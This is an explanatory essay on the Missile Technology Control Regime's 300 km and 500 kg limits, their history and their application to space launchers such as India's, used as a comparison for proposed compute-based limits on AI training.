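# The Missile Technology Control Regime's range and payload limits as a model for limits on AI training

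## What the missile regime limits, and what a limit on AI training would limit

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement among 35 governments to restrain exports of rockets, drones and the technology used in them. Seven industrialised countries founded it in 1987: Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under its best-known rule, the member governments, or partners, have agreed to refuse almost every export of a rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. They want to slow the spread of vehicles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Much of the same technology is used to launch satellites.

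A limit on AI training would also be numerical, set by the amount of computation used to train an AI system. Some governments already use such numbers to decide which developers must report and test their systems. A few proposals would go further and forbid training above a set amount. The missile regime's record is relevant to those proposals because governments have applied its numerical limits to a technology with both military and civilian uses for almost forty years. However, the regime restricts what its partners sell abroad, while a training limit would restrict what states do at home, and this difference affects every comparison between the two.

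### How the regime works

The regime's rules are in two documents, a short set of Guidelines and a long technical annex that lists the controlled items in two categories. Category I contains complete rockets and drones that can carry a 500 kg payload 300 km, their major subsystems (such as rocket stages, engines, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles) and the factories that make them. Rockets include ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles and the sounding rockets that scientists use to study the upper atmosphere. Drones include cruise missiles, target aircraft and reconnaissance aircraft. Category II is longer and less strict. It covers propellants, navigation instruments, test equipment and other goods with civilian uses, along with complete systems that can fly 300 km with a payload of any weight. Partners judge these exports case by case.

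The MTCR Guidelines prescribe "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever the buyer's purpose. A government may approve a sale only on rare occasions. It must first obtain binding assurances from the buyer's government, and it must itself take responsibility for keeping the item in its stated use. Until further notice, partners will not authorise the export of any Category I production facility, which is the only absolute prohibition in the Guidelines.

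Suppose an Italian company wants to sell a stage of a large launch rocket to a foreign space agency. The company applies to the Italian government, because the regime does not issue licenses. The stage is a Category I item, so officials presume they will refuse the sale, even if the agency plans to launch only weather satellites. They would presume the same if the buyer's country belonged to the regime, since partners have affirmed that membership entitles nobody to technology. If another partner has already refused to export the item and notified the others, Italy must consult that partner before approving the sale.

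Partners call this last step the "no-undercut" policy, and it is meant to stop one seller from profiting from another's restraint. Accounts of its strength differ. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a think-tank critique of the regime, describes a promise to deny whatever any other partner has denied. The MTCR's own explanation mentions only a much weaker duty to consult, under which Italy could still sell after consulting. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021) points out that no partner can veto another's exports. The Guidelines leave each transfer to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement".

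The regime is not a treaty, imposes no legal obligations and has no provisions for verifying compliance, so no inspector would follow the rocket stage to its destination. When doubts arise, partners raise them bilaterally. The regime has no formal secretariat, so France circulates the documents and hosts meetings between the annual plenaries. Collective decisions, including the admission of new partners and changes to the annex, require consensus. Brockmann, Bromley and Héau (2022) found in *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* that consensus had become still harder to reach after Russia invaded Ukraine, since both countries are partners. They suggested that the partners explore majority voting for a few non-binding decisions.

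States can follow the regime's rules without joining it. The MTCR lists four such adherents: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. China agreed in 1992 to apply the Guidelines and sought membership in 2004, but the partners have not admitted it.

The rules are legally binding only where national law or the United Nations Security Council makes them so. Each partner writes the controls into its own law. United States law also provides for sanctions against companies and governments that export listed items to certain countries, and partner status does not exempt them. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, notes that the Security Council used the list in the regime's annex to define which missile-related goods its embargoes on Iran and North Korea covered. The Council's decision made a voluntary list part of a binding prohibition,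 but only for exports to those two countries.

### What partners may build and keep

The Guidelines apply to transfers "to any destination beyond the Government's jurisdiction or control", so they do not cover a partner's own missile programme. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all belong to the regime and keep long-range nuclear missiles. India joined in 2016 without giving up its own. Spector writes that the regime has "rarely acted to constrain" the missile capabilities of the major nuclear powers.

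Some countries did give up missiles to join. The United States supported several applicants only if they eliminated Category I systems, and it also required South Africa to end a space launch programme. These were the terms of one powerful partner, which applied them unevenly. It exempted the recognised nuclear-weapon states and in 1998 let Ukraine keep its Scud missiles. A separate voluntary instrument, the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, does call for restraint in states' own development of ballistic missiles. No treaty forbids the missiles themselves, which, as Brockmann and colleagues observe, sets them apart from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

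A state that already has missiles gives up fairly little by joining the regime. It loses some sales, but it keeps its arsenal and gains some protection against new rivals. A training limit, by contrast, would bear hardest on the countries and companies with the most advanced AI. The regime's success in attracting partners is therefore weak evidence that leading AI powers would accept limits on themselves.

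### Training runs and how to measure them

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, a developer sets these numbers by feeding the model data, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating the process an enormous number of times. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

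Each adjustment takes arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number measures the size of a training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. A chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice, would take almost 1,300 years to do the arithmetic for GPT-4. Ten thousand such chips would take about a month and a half. Because runs of this size require large concentrations of expensive, specialised chips, many researchers think computing power, or "compute", is the part of AI development that governments could most easily observe.

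A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Belfield concedes that regulating a model by its abilities would be more direct. However, developers and governments often discover those abilities only after training, or even after release. A developer can estimate the computation in advance, so the threshold serves as a proxy. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the first one in force came with a United States executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, and the European Union's AI Act provides for another. Both thresholds trigger extra duties rather than a ban on training.

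After the first large training run, developers usually continue with post-training, which is further training that teaches the model, for example, to follow instructions or work through problems step by step. Anyone drafting a limit must decide whether this later computation counts towards the total. Running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Inference can use the same chips as training, so an inspector who finds a busy data centre cannot tell from that alone whether anyone there is training a model.

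Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify these open-weight models, and no later rule can reliably recall the copies. Export controls have particular trouble with such models. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that these controls generally exempt software and information in the public domain, and that authorities find it much harder to detect a model crossing a border electronically than a piece of equipment crossing one. A limit on training would apply earlier, before there were weights to publish or send.

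### What a training limit would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes detailed limits on AI training. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above an upper threshold (10²⁴ FLOP in the draft). Runs between that and a lower threshold would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could go on using existing AI systems. A company in California could not train a model above the upper threshold, even if it meant to use the model only for medical research and never let it leave the building. The missile regime places no comparable limit on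 rocket builders within its partner countries.

Much of the rest of the draft is about making such a ban work. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would also restrict some research, because better methods would otherwise let developers build AI with dangerous abilities while staying under the threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead.

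Their draft does include export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, and this is the part closest to the missile regime. Belfield instead proposes using trade restrictions as leverage over domestic policy. States could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their domestic regulation of AI.

Governments have also tried controlling the export of finished models, which restricts who may have a model but does not limit the training of the next one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an order of 12 June 2026 that required the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. The order also treated giving access to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, as an export. The Commerce Department ended the measure on 30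 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### The regime in writing on AI governance

Researchers looking for precedents for international AI agreements have mostly turned to treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the agencies that inspect under them, as the strongest models for enforceable commitments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on the same two treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers a much wider range of comparisons, including civil aviation, climate science, the European physics laboratory CERN, and treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles.

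Papers on AI governance seldom do more than list the missile regime. Belfield names it in a footnote among other export control regimes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security arrangements in some detail, but its export control case is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for treating advanced chips as governments treat enriched uranium, and its models are the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which coordinate controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials.

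The neglect of the missile regime is understandable, because Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential to an agreement on AI, and a regime without inspectors offers few lessons about inspection. The regime is more useful for studying matters that the nuclear and chemical comparisons leave in the background, above all what happens to a numerical limit when governments have to apply it to their own industries and to friendly countries.

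### Three questions for the comparison

The regime's founders based their range and payload limits on the shortest distance over which a state was likely to use a crude nuclear weapon and the weight of such a weapon. Range and payload are properties of the rocket, whereas a FLOP count describes how a model was trained, and as methods improve the same count yields a more capable model. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. Even for missiles, the numerical limits proved insufficient. From 1993 the partners also applied the presumption of denial to any missile if a government judged that the buyer wanted it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Arms Control Association calls that assessment more difficult and subjective than measuring what a missile can do.

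Civilian use raises a second problem. The MTCR describes the technology in a space launch vehicle as "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. Its Guidelines are not meant to impede national space programmes, provided that these could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, but a large launcher can hardly meet that condition. The overlap is greater in AI because a single general-purpose model can help one user with drug research and another with a cyberattack, whereas a rocket builder must decide whether to fit a satellite or a warhead.

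The missile regime has survived non-compliance by both members and non-members, partly because it can fail in one country and still do some good in others. Iran, North Korea and Pakistan developed longer-range missiles outside the regime. The United States, a member, decided in 2020 to treat some large drones as Category II if they could not exceed 800 kilometres an hour. Since September 2025, it has reviewed drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Scher and colleagues do not think a limit on AI training could tolerate such failures. They argue that if only the cautious stop, the rest will carry on towards superintelligence, and one success anywhere could endanger everyone.

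## How 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms were chosen, 1982 to 1987

The regime's two limits came from an American attempt to define a missile that could carry a nuclear weapon. In the late 1970s, several countries with civilian and suspected military nuclear programmes were also building rockets. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India launched its SLV-3 space rocket in 1980. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists these among the events that worried the US government.

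Most of these programmes still depended on foreign help. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) traces their components, machinery and expertise to a small number of mainly industrialised countries, including the United States. In 1980 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that a buyer could obtain American missile technology piece by piece through ordinary commercial licences. The agency had already looked at other approaches, according to CSIS. One was to assist only countries that agreed to keep their rockets peaceful. Another was to seek global restrictions on ballistic missiles as "weapons of ill repute", an idea that American negotiators raised with the Soviet Union in 1978 and 1979 without result. The Reagan administration settled on export controls.

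### From a directive to a working definition

President Reagan set the policy on 30 November 1982 in the White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982), a classified directive usually known as NSDD-70. It applied to any unmanned rocket or jet-powered vehicle that was equipped to deliver a nuclear warhead, or that someone could reasonably modify to carry one "beyond an immediate tactical area". The directive contained no figures for range or weight, so officials had to decide what counted as a reasonable modification or a tactical area. They could exempt friendly countries case by case with the president's approval.

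Reagan also told officials to seek cooperation from other supplier countries and to consult them on which items to restrict. A definition that depended so heavily on American judgement would have been hard to share. Two governments could read "a significant distance", another phrase in the directive, differently, and each would have had a commercial reason to favour the reading that suited its exporters.

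Speier (1995), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, gives a first-hand account of how American officials arrived at more precise limits. He joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1982 to start its non-proliferation policy office, and for ten years he helped design, negotiate and implement the regime. Vann Van Diepen, who later led the American government's work on it, cautions in a foreword that the account reflects Speier's own perspective, "including a dislike of the State Department". This is a reason to be careful with Speier's verdicts on other officials, but it has less bearing on where the figures came from. A Canadian government release that Ozga cites also gives a reason for the payload limit similar to Speier's.

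In a passage that CSIS reprints, Speier describes a Defense Department working group that met on 3 June 1983. The group tentatively defined a nuclear-capable missile as one with a payload of at least 500 kg, a range of at least 300 km, and an accuracy of 10 km or better at full range. It also suggested prohibiting the export of complete missiles, complete factories and possibly major subsystems, a structure that Category I still has. Under such a ban, a country that wanted a missile would have to assemble it from smaller parts, which is much harder.

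### The reasons for each figure

The payload figure came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. A staff member in its Z Division, a group that worked on nuclear non-proliferation, estimated that the lightest warhead countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The working group chose a figure near the bottom of the estimate, which made the limit stricter. A 1,000 kg limit would have excluded a missile able to carry 900 kg, even though that missile could have carried most of the warheads in the estimate.

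To set the range limit, officials looked at a map of Korea, the most compact region to which they expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. Military planners there would want to keep their missiles well back from the demilitarised zone and still reach targets far beyond it. According to Speier, the "minimum range likely to be interesting to local strategic planners" appeared to be about 300 km. In larger regions a country would need a longer range, so a limit that worked for Korea would work elsewhere.

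Other accounts explain the 300 km differently. Bowen writes that the founders were thinking mainly of distances in the Middle East. The Canadian release refers to most of the regions where a country might consider using nuclear missiles, and adds that 300 km was a convenient and achievable figure for international controls. These explanations are compatible, since Korea may have supplied the number in 1983, while the spread of missiles in the Middle East gave governments more reason to agree on it later. The Canadian explanation suggests that the figure survived partly because it was easy to negotiate.

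Speier's third figure, 10 km, was a "circular error probable", the radius of a circle around the target within which half the missiles would land. The group had in mind a 20-kiloton weapon, slightly more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, aimed at a spread-out city. An error of about 10 km was the smallest that would significantly reduce the damage, so less accurate missiles were less of a concern.

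The negotiators dropped the accuracy requirement. The U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), the fact sheet that accompanied the announcement, defines complete Category I systems by range and payload alone. One likely reason is that the accuracy requirement would have made little difference. A missile that misses by 10 km is extremely inaccurate by military standards, so few guided missiles would have failed to meet the requirement, and a buyer could have fitted better guidance after delivery. Dropping it also made the rule slightly stricter, because a seller could no longer justify an export by citing the missile's poor accuracy.

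### Agreement among seven governments

CSIS says the talks began in 1982, while Bowen says 1983. By 1985 the seven governments had agreed on the main terms. Bowen reports that the United States needed about 18 months to persuade the others that missile controls had to include space launch vehicles.

The Soviet Union, which dominated the trade in complete missiles, took no part in the negotiations. American officials said they wanted to negotiate with close allies first and approach Moscow later. Bowen thinks it more likely that they expected a refusal, since Moscow earned money and influence from its missile exports. The seven countries that negotiated therefore agreed on a limit that applied to a rival supplier's main product. The exports they gave up themselves were mostly components, production equipment and space technology. Ozga notes that the final rules were almost the same as existing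 American export restrictions, so the United States had to change very little.

The White House (1987) announced the regime on 16 April 1987. It stressed that a common list of controlled items would keep any of the seven member countries from gaining a commercial advantage. According to Ozga, France, Italy and West Germany did not announce their participation. The two figures that remained from the working group's definition, 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms, had not changed in four years.

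The founders left out piloted aircraft, even though many can carry a nuclear bomb much farther than 300 km. According to Bowen, a Reagan administration official defended this choice at the press conference by arguing that missiles offered greater speed and surprise, and that there was "no feasible way" to control aircraft as effectively. Countries had been trading aircraft for decades, and the market was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The founders restricted a technology that was still scarce enough to control, and accepted that a determined state might deliver a nuclear weapon some other way.

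### How governments measure range and payload

For its first fifteen years, the regime had numerical limits but no agreed way of measuring a missile against them. Partners settled the definitions at a meeting in Warsaw in September 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*. Speier told the association that some members had been calculating the range of cruise missiles at unfavourable altitudes. A jet-powered missile burns more fuel per kilometre in the dense air near the ground, so a government that assumed a low flight path could declare a missile exportable even though it would exceed 300 km if it flew higher.

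The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the maximum distance a vehicle can travel in stable flight, measured along the Earth's surface. Governments must assume full fuel tanks, a standard atmosphere and no wind. For a rocket, they use the trajectory that gives the greatest range. For a drone or cruise missile, they use a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. They must ignore operating restrictions and the reach of any radio link. A drone with enough fuel to fly 600 km therefore has a range of 600 km, even if its operator can control it only out to 200 km.

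Payload is the total mass that the vehicle can carry or deliver and does not use to maintain flight. It is usually more than the weight of the explosive, and a seller cannot get below 500 kg by counting only part of the load. For a ballistic missile whose warhead section separates in flight, the payload includes the whole re-entry vehicle with any guidance equipment of its own, the decoys, the arming and fuzing mechanisms, and the removable supporting structures. For a space launch vehicle, it includes the satellite and the adapter that attaches it to the rocket.

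These definitions prevent a seller from relying on the way a customer plans to operate a missile. But the missile's owner can still replace a heavy warhead with a lighter one and fly it farther. The MTCR annex addresses this with a one-sentence trade-off rule, which says that governments reviewing an export must "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload. A missile that flies 250 km with a 900 kg warhead belongs in Category I if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km. The trade also works in reverse. A missile that a seller advertises as carrying 400 kg over 400 km may be able to carry 500 kg over 300 km.

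### A worked example of the trade-off rule

The effect is large enough to see in a simple calculation. A rocket gains speed by throwing exhaust gas backwards, and the gain depends on how much lighter the rocket becomes as it burns its propellant. Engineers calculate it with the rocket equation:

speed gained = exhaust velocity × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass at burnout)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and burnout is when the engine stops. An illustrative missile similar to the Soviet Scud has a mass of 5,900 kg at launch and 2,200 kg at burnout, including a 985 kg payload. It burns 3,700 kg of propellant, and the gas leaves the engine at 2,256 metres per second. The equation gives a speed gain of about 2,226 m/s. Gravity and air resistance reduce this by perhaps 500 m/s during the climb, leaving about 1,726 m/s.

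The range of an object launched at the best angle is roughly v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. With g at 9.81 m/s², the missile travels about 304 km. This formula ignores the distance covered while the engine is burning, the curvature of the Earth and air resistance, but it is accurate enough to show how payload affects range.

If the owner fits a 500 kg payload and changes nothing else, the missile burns the same amount of propellant but has 485 kg less to accelerate. Its launch mass falls to 5,415 kg and its burnout mass to 1,715 kg.

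| Payload | Mass at launch | Mass at burnout | Speed at burnout, after losses | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 985 kg | 5,900 kg | 2,200 kg | 1,726 m/s | 304 km |
| 750 kg | 5,665 kg | 1,965 kg | 1,889 m/s | 364 km |
| 500 kg | 5,415 kg | 1,715 kg | 2,094 m/s | 447 km |

Cutting the payload roughly in half raises the speed at burnout by only about a fifth, but range depends on the square of speed, so the range rises by almost half.

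This helps to explain why accounts of the Scud seem to contradict each other. Bowen gives the range of the Scud-B, the version that the Soviet Union sold most widely to Arab countries, as 280 km, which alone would put it just outside Category I. Yet Speier (1997), in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing*, counted Scuds as Category I systems. Both can be right if 280 km is the range with the standard warhead. In the example, if the losses are raised until the fully loaded missile flies only 280 km, it can still fly about 420 km with a 500 kg payload.

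The calculation leaves out some engineering problems. A lighter nose can make a missile unstable, and a faster missile undergoes more heating and stress, so the owner may need to add ballast or strengthen the structure. The annex gives no formula and does not specify how much modification a government should assume. Governments can therefore disagree about the same missile, as the United States and China did over the Chinese M-11.

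A training limit would need a similar rule. A developer that keeps its first large training run below a compute threshold can make up some of the lost ability through post-training, or by using more computation each time the model answers a question. Regulators would have to judge what the model could do after such changes, and they would have no equivalent of the rocket equation to calculate it from a few measurements.

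### The test of intent, 1993

The 1987 rules dealt only with nuclear weapons. Chemical and biological warheads can be much lighter than the crude nuclear device in the Livermore estimate, and Ozga points out that they fit on small rockets well below both limits. Applying the 500 kg limit more strictly would not stop exports of these rockets.

In January 1993 the partners extended the regime to delivery systems for all weapons of mass destruction. They kept the two limits where they were and added a second test, based on the buyer's intended use. Ozga notes that members regularly exported smaller missiles to countries outside the regime, so lowering the limits would have affected established trade. It would also have caught many weapons that had nothing to do with chemical or biological warfare.

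In the current MTCR Guidelines, this test covers any missile, "whether or not in the Annex", and every item on the regime's list. A government must judge the buyer's intentions on all available, persuasive information, including the buyer's missile and space programmes and its government's assurances. Even a small battlefield rocket is subject to the presumption of denial if officials believe the buyer will fill it with nerve agent.

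The United States had already run into a similar problem with components. Bowen writes that the Commerce Department could not legally block an export on missile grounds unless the item was on the regime's list. Iraq had obtained useful unlisted equipment. In December 1990 the Bush administration began requiring a licence for any export, listed or not, if the exporter knew, or the government had told it, that the goods might go to a missile project of concern. The Guidelines now call for every partner's law to include a similar control.

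The intent test restored much of the discretion that the working group's numbers had removed. It also requires intelligence about the buyer, which partners may not fully share or may interpret differently. Such a test would be of limited use in a training limit, because a developer with no harmful intent may train a general-purpose model and release it to millions of people, some of whom do intend harm.

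### Why the limits were workable

Both figures had a basis outside the negotiations, in the weight of nuclear weapons and the distances between military targets. This gave seven governments with different industries a reason to accept the same limits, and it helps to explain why the 2024 annex still uses the figures that the working group proposed in 1983. Livermore's estimate was a forecast whose upper end was more than twice its lower end, and the choice of 300 km was partly a matter of convenience. But a rough physical basis was enough, because the weight of a new nuclear state's first warhead was unlikely to fall sharply from one year to the next. A compute threshold has no such basis at present, because the amount of training that would make a model dangerous is unknown and falls as methods improve.

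The missile market in 1987 also helped. According to CSIS, the Scud was then the only widely available complete missile that exceeded the limits. The seven founders could therefore restrict complete missiles without giving up much existing business, and they had few borderline cases to argue about. Those few were important, however. The Scud-B and the M-11 both had published ranges of 280 km, close enough to the limit that their classification depended on the trade-off rule. AI developers can choose more freely how close to come to a limit, because they can make a training run almost any size. For example, a developer facing a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP could plan a run of 9 × 10²³.

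Finally, outsiders can estimate what a ballistic missile can do. Analysts can estimate its size from photographs and track its flight tests by radar, and the example above needed only five numbers. The estimate does not have to be very precise. Changing the assumed losses lowered the range with a 500 kg payload from 447 km to about 420 km, which is still well inside Category I. Cruise missiles are harder to judge because their owners can alter range and payload more easily, and members exploited the missing definitions in the case of cruise missiles.

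The computation used to train an AI model is even harder to determine from outside. An inspector can estimate it reasonably well from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, but cannot tell from the finished model how much data the developer used. To find that out, the inspector would need the developer's records or evidence of what the chips were doing during the months of training.

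## Space launchers under the missile rules, from 1987

The limits of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms classify rockets by power rather than purpose, so Category I includes both missiles and satellite launchers. Yet the Guidelines state that the rules are not meant to impede the work of space agencies. The 1987 text, quoted in Martinez's *The Legal Implications of High Technology Export Controls for Commercial Activities* (1992), limited this assurance to programmes that "could not contribute to nuclear weapons delivery systems".

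The value of this assurance depends on whether "could not" refers to a government's plans or to what its hardware can do. Under the first reading, a peaceful programme qualifies. Under the second, hardly any launcher does, and the assurance protects only such things as satellites, ground stations and launches bought from other countries. The partners disagreed about this at first. *Emerging National Space Launch Programs* (Chow 1993), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, reports that some of them were close to selling launcher technology abroad between 1987 and 1989. The United States favoured the second, stricter reading and pressed the others to adopt it.

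### What launchers and missiles have in common

In *U.S. Space Aid to India*, Speier writes that someone once asked President Kennedy how the Atlas rocket that carried the astronaut John Glenn into orbit differed from the Atlas missiles aimed at the Soviet Union. Kennedy answered "attitude", which can mean either the direction a rocket points or its owner's disposition.

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km per second. A warhead can reach a distant target at a lower speed. Ignoring air resistance, the minimum is

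v = 7.9 km/s × √(2 sin(θ/2) ÷ (1 + sin(θ/2)))

where θ is the angle between the launch site and the target as seen from the centre of the Earth. For a target 3,000 km away, θ is about 27 degrees and the warhead needs 4.9 km/s. For one 10,000 km away, θ is about 90 degrees and it needs 7.2 km/s. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit therefore has speed to spare, and its owner can use the surplus to carry something heavier.

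| | Space launcher | Long-range ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| Stages and engines | Must reach about 7.8 km/s | Must reach up to about 7 km/s, with similar or identical hardware |
| Guidance | Steers towards an orbit | Steers towards a point on the ground |
| Trajectory | Levels off and stays in space | Follows an arc back to Earth |
| Payload | A satellite | A warhead in a re-entry vehicle that protects it from heat |
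| Fuel | Sometimes very cold liquids, loaded shortly before launch | Usually solid fuel, or liquids that keep at ordinary temperatures |
| Readiness | Long preparation at a fixed site | Often minutes, from a mobile or protected launcher |

Thomas Mahnken and Janne Nolan, in a chapter of *Space Power Interests* (Hayes, 1996), describe how a space launcher could be converted into a missile. Engineers would replace the satellite with a warhead and a re-entry vehicle. They could use published designs to make a simple heat shield from fibre and resin, which would add only about 35 to 45 kg. Most launchers already have guidance accurate enough to hit a city. The hardest part would be making a nuclear warhead small enough to fit. Missiles able to survive an enemy attack would also need solid fuel and mobile or hardened launchers, which a space programme may never develop. The differences between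 space launchers and missiles therefore matter more to a state that wants a dependable arsenal than to one that would accept a few weapons.

Inspectors could monitor a launcher programme much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. Chow thought they could probably prevent the diversion of rocket stages while a country was complying. But the country's engineers would still learn things they could use in permitted short-range missiles, and its government could renounce the agreement at any time. Iraq fired its 600 km missile at Iran in large numbers only seven months after the missile's first flight test. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (1993) argued that a country could reprogramme a launcher for an attack within hours. Peter Zimmerman, in another chapter of the Hayes collection, was more hopeful and saw no insurmountable technical obstacle to telling peaceful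 launches from missile tests. Both views can be correct, because inspectors may be able to identify a launch as peaceful without being able to prevent a later conversion.

Chow compared launchers to "peaceful nuclear explosions", with which engineers once hoped to dig canals and harbours. The drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty saw no way to permit these while banning bombs, so they forbade non-nuclear states to develop either. In return, nuclear-weapon states promised to share the benefits of any peaceful explosions at low cost. Chow proposed a similar bargain for space, in which the major powers would withhold launcher technology but launch anyone's satellites at a reasonable price.

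Supplier governments have refused to sell launcher technology, offered launch services instead, and supplied the technology to countries they trusted. India has experienced all three policies.

### India's SLV-3 and the Agni missile

India's space programme grew out of scientific cooperation. Between 1963 and 1975, more than 350 American, French, Soviet and British sounding rockets took off from an Indian range, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *India's Missiles* (1989). A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, an Indian engineer, trained for four months in the United States in 1963 and 1964 and visited the site where NASA was flying the Scout, a small satellite launcher. In 1965 the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission asked NASA what an Indian version would cost. NASA replied that the State Department would have to decide on any technology transfer, but sent technical reports on the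 Scout's unclassified design.

Kalam went on to build the SLV-3, which put a satellite into orbit in July 1980. Like the Scout, it was 23 metres long, had four solid-fuel stages and could lift 40 kg. Kalam moved to India's defence research organisation in 1982, and in May 1989 India tested the Agni, a missile with essentially the same first stage as the SLV-3. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also traced the Agni's heat shield and guidance to the space programme, though the evidence on guidance was circumstantial. India had not described the system, so the magazine inferred its origin from work that Indian engineers had done with West Germany's aerospace agency.

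The SLV-3 also shows why partners need the trade-off rule for launchers. Its 40 kg payload was less than a tenth of the regime's payload limit, but the Agni's designers put a shorter liquid-fuel stage on top of the SLV-3's first stage and aimed to carry one ton about 2,400 km.

The Agni gave the founders good reason to treat launchers as missiles, but India already had the crucial stage when they announced the regime in 1987. Refusing export licences after that could not take back the Scout reports or the training India had received. India was also unusual. Speier points out that China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all built missiles first and adapted them into launchers. The fear that a civilian launcher will become a long-range missile is therefore sound as engineering, but there have been few actual cases so far.

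### The Russian engines

India next wanted to put communications satellites into geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. It sought a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, for the rocket's top stage. These engines get more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, but the hydrogen must stay below about −253 °C.

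The supplier was Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Soviet and later the Russian space programme. Martinez dates the contract to January 1991 and puts its value at slightly less than $200 million. It covered two engines and, as FlightGlobal reported, the technology to make more. American officials said that all the partners considered the deal inconsistent with the Guidelines, according to a statement kept by the Federation of American Scientists. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO). The sanctions banned licensed American exports to the two organisations, imports from them and government contracts with them. Neither Russia nor India belonged to the regime, but Congress had written the sanctions law specifically to cover transfers between non-members.

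Indian officials replied that the engine had no military use and accused Washington of protecting its own space industry. U. R. Rao, the head of ISRO, complained that the Guidelines were so vague that he could argue "a bullock cart violates the MTCR" if it could carry nuclear weapons. India's technical argument was strong. The Wire Science points out that crews need days to fuel a cryogenic engine and load it onto a rocket, whereas an army needs missiles it can fire at short notice. Speier conceded that a missile with a cryogenic stage would be vulnerable before launch, but he feared that India might build one anyway and use it to strike first. He cited reports that India planned an intercontinental missile called the Surya, possibly with the Russian engine. India instead developed the Agni-5, which uses solid fuel in every stage, and first tested it in April 2012.

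The engine was still on the regime's list, because the partners control large rocket engines whatever fuel they burn. With such a list, officials don't have to guess how a buyer might use each item, but the list also covers some items that would make poor weapons.

The United States settled the dispute mainly with Russia. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that it threatened further sanctions and offered the prospect of "billions" in contracts, including the chance to launch American commercial satellites. It also offered Russia a part in the planned space station, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*. In July 1993 Russia agreed to supply finished engines but no technology or production equipment. Glavkosmos objected, but the United States and Russia signed a memorandum on missile exports in September. The revised contract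 gave India seven flight engines and two mock-ups for ground tests.

This compromise complied with the regime's absolute ban on exporting factories. India could launch seven rockets and would then need another supplier or its own engine. But the technology may not have stayed in Russia. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that Indian space scientists said they had already obtained drawings of the engine from Russian experts.

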